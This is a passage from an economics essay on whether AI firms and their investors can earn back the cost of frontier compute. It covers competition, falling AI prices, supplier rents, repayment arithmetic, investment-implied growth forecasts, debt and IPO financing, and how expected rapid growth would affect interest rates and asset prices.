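Users get whatever value the firms don't keep. The profits are before training costs. The top row is hard to achieve because the owner would need to know how much each customer could pay and stop customers from reselling the work. A monopolist that charges a single price sells only half as much as competing firms would, so a quarter of the possible value is never created.

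On these numbers, Amodei is right that a handful of rivals can keep a large share. But high entry costs may not limit the market to a handful of firms when the potential profits are this large. Suppose that staying at the frontier costs each firm $1 trillion a year. New firms would enter until there were 14. Together they would make about $15 trillion a year before training costs and less than $1 trillion after them. The number would stay at three only if the cost per firm were above $9.6 trillion a year. The skill required and a shortage of chips could keep entrants out even if the cost didn't, though chip suppliers would charge more because of the shortage.

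Cournot's result also requires firms to choose quantities before they compete on price. If two firms sell the same thing and both have spare capacity, undercutting alone can drive the price down to cost. The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that Cournot's outcome can still occur when firms build capacity first and set prices later. AI firms commit to compute years ahead, which supports Amodei's view. But if demand then falls short of their forecasts, they all have idle chips at once, and a price war is likely.

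Patel objected that there were already three leading firms and none made a profit. Amodei answered that each model is profitable when considered separately. A model might cost $1 billion to train, bring in $4 billion the next year and cost $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile the company spends $10 billion training the next model and reports a loss. The losses would end once spending on training levels off, as he thinks it must when it becomes large relative to the economy. In his example, a firm buys $100 billion of compute a year and uses half for training and half to serve customers. The customers pay $150 billion, which leaves a profit of $50 billion.

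Patel replied that a firm that stopped training would keep its margins for only a couple of months. If that is right, training is more like the flour a bakery has to buy every week than an investment that ends, and it should be counted as a cost when calculating the capture rate.

Amodei himself raised the counter-argument that if AI models can build AI models, anyone might be able to enter the industry. He thinks this would commoditize the whole economy at once, not AI in particular. But AI research consists largely of thinking and running experiments, so abundant AI might erode AI firms' advantages well before it erodes a copper mine's. The mine's owner could then keep its profits while the firm that built the AI lost its own.

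### Falling prices, high margins

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the cost for AI to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. By their comparison, the price of AI is falling four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing did.

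The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter after two years. One suggested explanation is that the first firm to reach that level can briefly charge a premium. Nordhaus found roughly this pattern for innovations in general, though it was much slower.

A firm can keep the same margin when its price falls, though, if its costs fall as fast. If a firm charges $10 for a job that costs it $1.50, its gross margin, the fraction of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 85%. If the price and the cost both fall 13-fold, to 77 cents and 11.5 cents, the margin is still 85%. The profit on each job also falls 13-fold, so the firm has to sell 13 times as many jobs to earn as much as before.

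Much of the decline in prices comes from lower costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year and attributes about threefold of that to more efficient algorithms. Cheaper hardware and competition together would account for the remaining factor of roughly two or three.

Anthropic has a high gross margin but keeps little of it. By Kahn's figures, the company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, a gross margin of 85%. It spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research, which left 26% of revenue before it paid its staff. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that only one of the company's last seven quarters was profitable.

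Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading firms can charge. Suppose an open model does a job for $1 and gets it right 90% of the time, a frontier model gets it right 98% of the time, and each mistake costs the customer $50. The frontier model then saves the customer an average of $4 per job in mistakes, so the customer would pay up to $5 for it. If the open model improves to 97%, the customer would pay only up to $1.50.

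Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten the leading firms less than they seem to, because those firms' own models keep getting better, and cheaper at every level of performance. But customers stay with the leading firms only because prices fell, so keeping them doesn't protect the firms' profits.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. But revenue understates how widely firms use open models, because a company that downloads one and runs it on its own computers pays the developer nothing.

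### Chips, power, land and users

At the moment, a large part of what AI firms collect goes to their suppliers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 59% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure, or nearly $10 billion by Epoch AI's figures. Half of that was for compute under short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than under its long-term contracts. The company's operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15% that quarter, which Nolan attributes largely to the short-term compute. The extra payment is economic rent, because it goes to suppliers who happened to have chips available when few others did.

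OpenAI has given up even more. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes reported accounts for 2025, in which OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to one supplier, Microsoft, which therefore received more than OpenAI's entire revenue.

Microsoft and the other cloud companies pass much of this on to chipmakers. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75% for the year to January 2025, which is very high for a company that sells physical goods. Chipmakers in turn pay their own suppliers. Memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

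In the $120 trillion example, scarce chips could have the same effect as a monopoly. If there were only enough chips to do half the work that people would buy at cost, the price would rise to the monopoly level even with a hundred AI firms competing, and the chip owners would collect the $60 trillion. With enough chips for 90% of the work, they would collect about $22 trillion. But more chips can be made, and rents that large would pay for many new factories, so chip owners could expect to earn them only until the factories opened.

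Electricity might be the next input to run short. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the building and its equipment lasted five years on average, operation would be only about 11% of the total cost, so electricity suppliers currently get a small share. But a data centre that earned $10 billion a year beyond the cost of its equipment could pay more than ten times its current operating cost and still break even. If power stations were the bottleneck, their owners could demand most of that $10 billion.

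Owners of land and mineral deposits could collect rent for longest, because nobody can manufacture more of either. How much they would collect depends on how easily machines can replace land and minerals. In the earlier case where land and machines were complements, a hundredfold rise in everything else left landowners with 84% of all income.

The AI firm could try to own the bottlenecks. Anthropic has started to build its own infrastructure, partly to escape expensive short-term contracts. But buying a scarce asset raises a firm's profit only if the seller underestimates what the asset will earn. Once everyone expects power stations to become extremely valuable, their price will reflect that, and a buyer can expect only an ordinary return.

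Users get whatever value these owners don't collect, but businesses that use AI may not keep their share. If AI saves one bakery $10,000 a year on book-keeping, that bakery earns $10,000 more. If every bakery saves the same amount, competition lowers the price of bread and the saving passes to customers. A bakery with the only licence to trade inside a railway station could keep its $10,000 until the station raised its rent.

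## When investors would be repaid

If an AI system produced as much as today's world economy, a firm that kept 2% of that output would be the most profitable in history. Its investors could still lose money, because they pay for the chips years before the income arrives, and the chips age in the meantime.

### The repayment condition

An investment repays its investors if the present value of what they can expect to receive is more than what they put in:

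D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + … > I

Here I is the outlay, D₁ is the cash investors expect after one year, D₂ after two years, and so on. The required return, r, is the yearly return they demand for waiting and bearing risk. If r is 15%, $100 received in a year is worth $87 today, and $100 received in ten years is worth $25.

Investors are repaid only when cash reaches them. In an earlier example, output took 11.5 years to grow a hundredfold. If the firm put all its profit into more machines for that long, investors who require 15% a year would need five dollars at the end for every dollar they put in. The firm could easily pay that if it had grown a hundredfold, but investors would have to trust it for more than a decade.

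Several things have to go right before any cash arrives. The system has to work while the hardware still has some life left, and the firm has to keep enough of the value as profit. Lenders and later shareholders have to leave something for the early investors, and governments have to honour the claim. Roughly,

expected payment = value created × chance that the system works in time × capture rate × early investors' share of profit × fraction left after tax or seizure

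Suppose an AI system would create $120 trillion of value a year, more than today's world economy produces, and has a 20% chance of working in time. Suppose also that the firm captures 2.2% of that value, Nordhaus's average for American innovators, that half of the profit goes to lenders and later shareholders, and that governments take 30% of the rest. The early investors can then expect $185 billion a year, which wouldn't repay $1 trillion spent on chips that last five years.

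### A trillion dollars of compute

If $1 trillion of compute lasts five years and investors require a 15% annual return, it has to earn about $298 billion of operating profit a year. Operating profit here means revenue minus electricity, staff and other running costs, with nothing deducted for wear on the chips.

The arithmetic is the same as for a loan. The balance starts at $1,000 billion and grows to $1,150 billion by the end of the first year, when a payment of $298 billion brings it down to $852 billion. It is $681 billion after two years, $485 billion after three and $259 billion after four, and the fifth payment pays it off.

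If income starts a year late, perhaps because the data centre is waiting for a power connection, the chips still become obsolete on the original schedule. Only four payments are left, and each has to be about $403 billion. The table gives the yearly profit needed for other delays and required returns.

| Income starts | Required return 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | $264 billion | $298 billion | $372 billion |
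| One year late | $347 billion | $403 billion | $529 billion |
| Two years late | $487 billion | $579 billion | $800 billion |
| Three years late | $767 billion | $936 billion | $1,356 billion |

Starting from the 15% case, a delay of one year does more harm than an increase in the required return to 25%.

All these sums are small next to the system's $120 trillion output, with $298 billion equal to a quarter of 1% of it and $403 billion to a third of 1%. Halving the output would hurt investors as much as halving the capture rate, but the capture rate is far less certain, since competition could push it from two-thirds to almost nothing. If $1 trillion bought an economy-sized system, investors should worry more about the capture rate and timing than about whether the system produced $120 trillion or $60 trillion.

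The system could cost much more than $1 trillion, though, and the profit needed would rise in proportion. If it cost $10 trillion, the firm would need $3 trillion a year in profit, or 2.5% of the system's $120 trillion output, slightly more than a capture rate of 2.2% would provide. If it cost $100 trillion, the firm would have to keep a quarter of the output.

### Amodei's bankruptcy arithmetic

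A firm can also run out of money before a good investment pays off. In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei used this risk to explain why Anthropic wasn't buying as much compute as his own forecasts seemed to justify. Building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so the company has to guess its revenue that far ahead.

If Anthropic had trusted that its revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, it could have committed to buying $1 trillion of compute a year for five years. But if revenue were $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". The company would be $200 billion short each year before paying its employees. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the annual compute bill.

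That second case shows that the danger is partly one of financing. If fivefold growth continued, sales in 2028 would be about $620 billion, and annualized revenue would pass $1 trillion before December. A lender who was sure of this would be willing to cover the $380 billion shortfall. But the firm would have to ask for the money just after its sales had fallen three-quarters short of its forecast, when few lenders would be sure that the growth would continue.

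Events have so far supported his caution. If Anthropic's run rate keeps growing as it did in the three months to October 2026, it will be about $230 billion at the end of 2027.

Patel objected that a laboratory with a "country of geniuses" wouldn't have to wait for customers, because it could have them do AI research or start companies. He said he would gladly spend $5 trillion on that. Amodei answered that $1 trillion of compute a year might not be worth much more to a firm than $300 billion, while a firm that was wrong about the date by a year would destroy itself. Patel is right that using the system in-house would remove one cause of delay, but a drug company staffed by geniuses would still have to run trials and sell the drug before it could pay for a data centre.

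Amodei is much more confident that the technology will work than that revenue will come quickly. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that trillions in revenue could follow the "country of geniuses" after one year, two years or even five, though he doubted it would take five. If chips last five years, a two-year wait nearly doubles the profit needed in each remaining year, and a five-year wait leaves no time to earn it.

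A wide margin makes such errors less dangerous. In his example, a firm forecasts $150 billion of revenue and spends $100 billion on compute, so revenue can fall a third short of the forecast before the firm loses money. The plan to spend $1 trillion against $1 trillion of forecast revenue has no margin, so any shortfall would cause a loss.

His caution is about a single company. He expects the whole industry's compute to roughly triple each year, from 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 to perhaps 300 in 2029. He estimates that each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so the industry would then be spending $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

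### What the spending implies

Most of the money comes from a few large technology companies. If they are behaving sensibly, their spending is evidence of what they expect AI to earn. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses this idea to forecast economic growth, starting with the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

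| Year | Capital spending of the five firms | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The 2026 forecast comes mostly from the companies. None had published a 2027 forecast, so Wachter and Wachter built their own from the leases, supply contracts and customer commitments listed in company filings.

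Spending in 2026 has run slightly ahead of Wachter and Wachter's forecast. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. At the end of October, the four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year, compared with the forecast of $690 billion. Microsoft had just cut its expected spending by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late delivering capacity. To reach the 2027 estimate, the four would have to raise spending by about another 35%.

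The forecast of growth rests on the premise that firms keep investing until the last dollar just earns its required return. Wachter and Wachter set that return at 15% and assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year. Each dollar of capital therefore has to earn 40 cents a year. The rest follows in four steps:

1. In 2022, the five firms spent $155 billion. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, their capital was worth $155 billion/0.25, or $620 billion.
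2. In the model, if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor x, firms want x times as much capital.
3. Building up to that level and replacing what wears out from 2024 to 2027 costs $620 billion × (1.75x − 0.75).
4. Spending over those four years comes to $2,452 billion, so x is about 2.7.

The AI sector made up about 3.1% of US output before the boom. If it grows 2.7-fold and nothing else changes, GDP rises by about 5%.

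Wachter and Wachter then suppose that the jump might happen again. They give 2029 and 2030 each a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold rise in productivity, which produces three scenarios. (Their "singularity" involves very fast growth but not infinite output.)

| | Moderate | Transformative | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further jumps | None | One | Two |
| Probability | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Extra US GDP growth by 2030, in total | 5% | 20% | 58% |
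| AI sector's share of output | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| Yearly AI investment afterwards | $441 billion | $1,186 billion | $3,192 billion |

Only the moderate scenario comes from the investment data; the other two depend on an assumed 50% chance of another jump each year. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it is the most uncertain probability, but the choice isn't neutral. If the chance were 10%, the probability of the singularity scenario would fall from 25% to 1%.

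The paper gives inconsistent figures for extra growth in that scenario. The extra growth is 58 percentage points in the abstract, results and conclusion, but about 40 in the introduction. The higher figure fits the model, in which three 2.7-fold jumps multiply the AI sector's output by 19.5. A sector that starts at 3.1% of the economy then adds about 57% to the economy's size. The figures for 2050 also differ, with extra growth of 200% in the introduction and 231% in the results section.

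The 2050 figures also depend on an assumed 4% chance of another jump each year after 2030. Wachter and Wachter get this from the stock market, where dividends are so low relative to share prices that total payouts would have to grow about 7% a year to justify those prices. But American companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares, which the dividend yield leaves out. The growth that share prices imply is therefore probably below 7%, and the chance of another jump below 4%.

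Even in the singularity scenario, AI would produce far less than today's world economy. The extra output, 58% of US GDP, is about $18 trillion, or 15% of world GDP. Wachter and Wachter put the AI sector's output after the first jump at $2.3 trillion a year, so it would take about four more jumps of the same size to match world GDP of $120 trillion.

### Whether the spending is rational

A simpler calculation gives the same 5% and makes its assumptions easier to see. From 2024 to 2027, the five firms spend $1,832 billion more than they would have at the 2022 level. After depreciation, that leaves them with about $1,050 billion of extra capital. Each dollar of this capital has to earn 40 cents a year, or $420 billion in total. In the model, capital receives a third of the AI sector's income, so the sector's output has to rise by three times $420 billion, or $1.26 trillion, which is about 5%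 of the starting level of US output.

One-third is a standard figure for capital's share of income in a whole economy, but it may be too low for AI. If capital received 59% of the AI sector's income, which is the share of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue that went to computing and infrastructure, the five firms' spending would imply only about 3% of extra GDP.

The 5% figure may also be too low. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026), Jessica Wachter agrees that the model leaves out any benefit to other industries from cheaper AI. In the model, AI companies "grab the profits and we all just pay them money", an outcome she hopes won't happen. If competition passes most of the gain to users, GDP could rise by much more than 5% while the investors lose money.

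$420 billion a year is a demanding target. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion. If they paid all of it to the owners of data centres, it would cover about a quarter of the target. The five firms also sell AI services directly and use AI to place advertisements, so they don't depend entirely on the two laboratories, and revenue has been growing fast. But to meet the target, customers will soon have to spend several times as much on AI as they do now.

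Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the premise could be wrong. Managers could all be too optimistic at once, as they were about fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, or each firm could be building for a market it expects to win from the others. To test the second possibility, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The jump in productivity that would justify a company's spending then ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

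This is good evidence that all five firms are betting on a large gain, but they can't all win the same customers. If each builds enough to serve half the market, together they will have two and a half times the capacity the market needs.

The model also leaves out bailouts. If managers expect the government to rescue their firms, they may invest even when the expected return is too low, and their spending would then overstate the rise in AI's productivity. Spending may instead understate the rise if managers are too cautious, or if firms with market power hold back investment to keep prices high.

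Jessica Wachter thinks the gains are real but is unsure whether they will arrive in 2028, 2030 or 2034. Those six years may not matter much for the economy as a whole, but they could determine whether someone who paid for chips in 2027 earns a good return or loses the whole investment.

Chipmakers and builders could suffer even if the investment pays off. In the moderate scenario, AI companies are right to spend $1,090 billion in 2027, but after that they need only $441 billion a year to replace what wears out, so their suppliers would lose 60% of their sales.

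### Railways, fibre and chips

Earlier investment booms often benefited the economy more than their investors. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) compares the size of those booms with that of the AI buildout. Its AI figure is based on the assumption that the United States adds 200 gigawatts of data centres at a cost of $8.2 trillion.

| Boom | Average yearly investment, share of US GDP |
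|---|---|
| AI data centres, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8% |
| Railways, 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8% |

Wachter and Wachter consider the railways the closest parallel. American companies had 9,000 miles of track in 1850, 164,000 in 1890 and 254,000 at the peak in 1916. They or their successors later abandoned 63% of the peak mileage, but mostly decades after the boom, once cars and lorries had taken over the traffic. Output per person had already nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. Wachter and Wachter conclude that a boom can overshoot even when the underlying gain is real.

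Railways can benefit the economy without repaying the people who bought their shares. After the panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of US track were in receivership. Jessica Wachter points out that the fibre-optic cables laid in the 1990s are all in use today, but WorldCom, which owned many of them, went bankrupt in 2002 and its shareholders lost everything.

Unused chips would be worth much less to the next owner than unused track or cable. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion goes on computing equipment and the rest on the building and its power supply. Equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year is worth 6% of its original price after ten years. If AI companies overbuild, they will leave behind large buildings and useful substations, but few useful chips.

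Because chips have short lives, a glut of them would mostly clear within five years if companies stopped buying, whereas too much railway track can depress freight rates for decades. This would help the firms that survived, but not whoever had paid for the excess chips.

### Lenders come first

The big technology companies used to pay for their data centres mainly out of their own income, but the bill is now too large for that. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the investment bank Morgan Stanley that their computing will require about $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2028. More than half would come from outside investors, and about 40% of the total would be debt. Most of the debt would be private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks.

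Debt increases both shareholders' gains and their losses. Suppose shareholders put up $600 billion of the $1 trillion of compute and the firm borrows the other $400 billion at 8%, repaid in equal instalments over five years. The lenders collect $100 billion a year. If the compute earns $298 billion a year, shareholders get $198 billion, a return of about 19%, compared with 15% without debt. If it earns only $200 billion a year, shareholders in a firm without debt would just get their money back. With the debt, the lenders still earn 8%, but shareholders lose a sixth of what they put in.

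Borrowing against some assets is much heavier than the 40% average. Technology companies tend to buy the chips with their own money, while outside lenders finance the buildings and power supply. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that debt often covers 70% to 80% of the cost of those assets. If debt covers 75% of a building's cost, a 25% fall in the building's value would leave the owners' equity worth nothing.

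OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so they would struggle to borrow on this scale themselves. They rent compute from cloud companies with good ratings, and those companies sign the long leases that satisfy lenders. If either one stopped paying, the cloud company would still owe rent on the building. Alphabet has also promised more than $70 billion of support for other companies' data centres and energy projects, according to filings that Wachter and Wachter examined. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that such arrangements move the risk to others without reducing it.

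Suppliers are also taking on some of the risk. *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) lists Google, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC among the main investors in Anthropic's share offering. Manufacturers, chiefly Nvidia, also let the data-centre company CoreWeave pay for its chips over time. In the telecoms boom, equipment makers such as Lucent lent to their customers, and when those customers failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the future sales.

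Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, think the danger to the wider financial system is moderate. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) argue that the boom can last only if AI firms meet very high expectations for their earnings. They also find that share prices have run far ahead of prices in the debt market. Part of that gap may be natural, since a lender gets back only the loan plus interest, however successful the firm is. But the gap also means that high share prices are poor evidence that AI firms can carry a lot of debt.

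OpenAI's accounts are the best evidence for the pessimists. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports revenue of $6.7 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.1 billion in the second quarter, then revenue of $10 billion and a loss of $10.9 billion in the third. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, so each extra dollar of sales came with $1.24 of extra spending, although the loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. Some of that spending is on models that haven't earned anything yet, and it could eventually pay off. Until it does, investors are funding part of what OpenAI pays its cloud suppliers.

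Anthropic lost far less in the same quarter, on higher revenue, so running a leading laboratory doesn't require heavy losses. Even so, the company warns in its prospectus that some of its investments "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*).

### Early shareholders and new ones

A firm can avoid debt by selling new shares, which reduces each existing owner's fraction of the company. Anthropic has just done this on a record scale. Its initial public offering raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, with shares priced at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). By the time the offering closed, Anthropic had sold 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion. A private sale brought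 the total to $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (December 4, 2026).

The new investors bought about 8% of the company, so someone who had owned 1% now owns about 0.92%. But the company also has $119.5 billion more in cash, so if the price was fair, that person's stake was worth $13.8 billion before and after the investment.

Dilution is costly to existing owners when a firm has to sell shares at a low price. If Anthropic had needed the same $119.5 billion when investors valued the rest of the business at only $120 billion, the existing owners would have had to give up about half of the company. A laboratory that bought too much compute would probably be in that position, since it would need the money just after its forecasts had proved wrong. Early investors could then lose most of their stake in a firm that later succeeded.

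Paying staff in shares also dilutes the owners. OpenAI's adjusted loss for the third quarter excludes $2.6 billion of such pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites the Wall Street Journal. That rate is a little over $10 billion a year. OpenAI is seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that valuation, the share awards dilute its owners by less than 1% a year, which matters much less than the operating losses.

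Unlike a chip, a share has no limited useful life, so its buyers can wait longer to be repaid, but the value they need rises each year they wait. If an investor paid $83 for an Anthropic share in November 2026 and receives no dividends, the share would have to be worth about $167 five years later to provide a required return of 15% a year. With the same number of shares, the company would then be worth about $3 trillion. At 25 times expected profit, the ratio Fortune used for large Nasdaq companies, that value would require a profit of about $120 billion a year, or 0.1% of today's world GDP.

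## What very fast growth does to interest rates and asset prices

Safe government bonds currently pay about 3% a year above inflation, while investors want 15% a year from an AI firm. If the whole economy grew 30% a year, safe bonds might have to pay 31%, and a firm raising money for chips would have to offer even more. Rates that high would also lower the prices of many assets whose income is years away.

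### The Ramsey rule

The standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, goes back to a theory of saving that the British mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928. Suppose someone is thinking of lending $1 for a year. She is impatient, so she discounts next year's benefits at a rate p. She also expects to be richer next year, when an extra dollar will matter less to her. If her consumption grows at a rate g, the value of an extra dollar falls at a rate of h × g. She will lend only if the interest makes up for both:

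r = p + hg

h measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if h is 1, and a quarter as much if h is 2. With p at 1% and h at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If the rate stayed at 3% when everyone expected 30% growth, nearly everyone would want to borrow against their future income and hardly anyone would want to lend.

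A bond that pays $1 a year forever is worth $1/r, where r is the interest rate. If the rate rises from 3% to 31%, the bond's value falls by about nine-tenths, from about $33 to about $3, even though its owner still receives $1 a year.

The interest rate also has to match what people can earn by building machines, as Trammell and Korinek point out for an economy where machines replace workers. In the earlier example of 40% growth, machines return 90% a year after allowing for wear. Under the Ramsey rule, the machines' owners would reinvest half the output only if h were about 2.2. If h were 1, they would reinvest 99% of output, and growth would be 89%.

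### Share prices when growth speeds up

A share's dividends can grow, which partly offsets a higher interest rate. If they grow at the same rate as the economy, and investors ignore risk, then

price/dividend = 1/(r − g) = 1/(p + (h − 1)g)

The table gives this ratio with p at 1% and growth compounded continuously.

| h | 2% growth | 30% growth for ever | 30% growth for ten years, then 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
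| 0.8 | 167 | no finite price | 288 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 33 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

At h = 1, faster growth raises dividend growth and the interest rate by the same amount, so the ratio doesn't change. At h = 2, the interest rate rises by more, and the ratio falls by 90%. When h is well below one, dividend growth exceeds the interest rate, so each year adds more to the share's value than the year before, and the calculated value is infinite. Actual share prices are finite, partly because growth that fast can't last for ever and partly because investors want a higher return for bearing risk.

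Economists don't agree on h. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, note that macroeconomists often use values above one, while researchers who study asset prices typically use values below one. They cite an estimate from mortgage choices that implies an h of 10. At that value, growth of 30% would make a share worth less than five months' dividends. (One sentence of their draft states the condition for falling share prices the wrong way round, but this example is correct.)

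### A much larger firm can be worth less today

Suppose h is 2 and a firm pays $10 billion a year in dividends, which grow with the economy. At 2% growth, the firm is worth $333 billion. Then investors learn that the economy will grow 30% a year from now on. The firm's value immediately falls to $32 billion, even though its dividends will now grow much faster. Ten years later it pays $201 billion a year, about 20 times as much as before the news, and is worth $648 billion, about twice as much as before.

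An AI firm could do much better if its dividends grew faster than the economy. At h = 1, growth cancels out, and a firm's value depends on its dividends as a fraction of total consumption. If that fraction jumped from 0.1% to 10% ten years from now, the firm would be worth about 90 times as much today. Owners of other firms would lose if the AI firm's gain reduced the fraction their firms paid out.

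The price of land whose rent grows with the economy follows the same formula as share prices. But if machines are poor substitutes for land, rents could grow much faster than the economy. In the earlier example where landowners' share of income rose from 5% to 84%, land would eventually be worth about 17 times as much relative to output if h is 1. Buildings would probably do worse than the land under them, because robots could construct more buildings.

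Higher interest rates would also raise the cost of financing compute. A required return of 15% is 12 percentage points above a safe rate of 3%. If the safe rate rose to 31% and that premium stayed the same, investors would require 43%. The $1 trillion of chips with a five-year life would then have to earn $516 billion a year, compared with $298 billion at 15%.

### Evidence that growth raises interest rates

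Chow and colleagues argue that interest rates can help forecast transformative AI, which they define as AI that either raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Either prospect gives people less reason to save, because they expect to be much richer later or not to be alive to spend the money. In the Ramsey rule, a 2% yearly chance of extinction acts like extra impatience and raises the interest rate by about 2 percentage points.

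Share prices are harder to interpret because extinction would make shares worthless, while growth might raise or lower their price. The winning firm might also not be listed. This was a serious problem in 2023, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed, but it is a smaller one now that Anthropic is.

To test the link with growth, they compared ten-year real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the same ten years. In countries with inflation-linked bonds, real rates were about 0.65 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point of expected consumption growth. In a larger sample from 89 countries, where they had to subtract forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, the figure was only 0.19. When they looked at changes over time instead of levels, the average was about 0.5.

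This is fair evidence that growth expectations raise interest rates, but those expectations explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. If h were 0.5, growth of 30% would still imply a rate of 16%, though this extrapolates far beyond the data. The evidence on extinction is less direct, because nobody has observed how a whole bond market responds to a risk of extinction. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

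### What low rates rule out

The first version of the argument appeared online in January 2023. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly wrong.

Rates have risen since then. The yield on ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It rose from 2.63% on November 6, 2026 to 2.92% ten days later (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026) and was 2.95% in early December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). With p at 1% and h at 1, investors who were sure of growth of about 2% a year would want that rate.

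Investors are not sure, however, and uncertainty makes a large difference. Suppose there is some chance that everyone's consumption grows 30% a year for the next ten years, and that otherwise it grows 2%. With the same p and h, the ten-year real yield would be:

| Chance of 30% growth | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 9.3% |
| Certain | 31% |

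At a 50% chance of explosive growth, average growth is 16%, but the yield is only 9.3%. People are much poorer in the slow-growth future, so the bond's payment is worth far more to them there, and that future largely determines the bond's price. A yield of 2.95% is therefore strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth within ten years, but only weak evidence that they rule it out. If nothing else had changed since 2022, a 13% chance of explosive growth would explain about all of the rise in the yield.

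Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that most of the rise in ten-year US yields between late February and September 2026 was in the real rate, but several things could have caused it. A Reuters columnist attributes part of the rise to AI investment and expected productivity, and also mentions an oil shock related to Iran. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin said that technology companies' borrowing to build data centres was probably already raising rates. But he attributed most of the increase since the pandemic to central banks' fight against inflation. The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but, in his view, far below what 30% growth would imply.

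AI could also raise rates without raising expected growth. Silicon Continent's *r without g* reports an estimate that Americans' demand for assets grew by 415% of GDP between 1950 and 2024, while the supply grew by 31% of GDP, which pushed real rates down. AI firms are now adding to the supply by issuing shares and debt, and savers may want a higher return to hold them.

### Reasons rates might stay low

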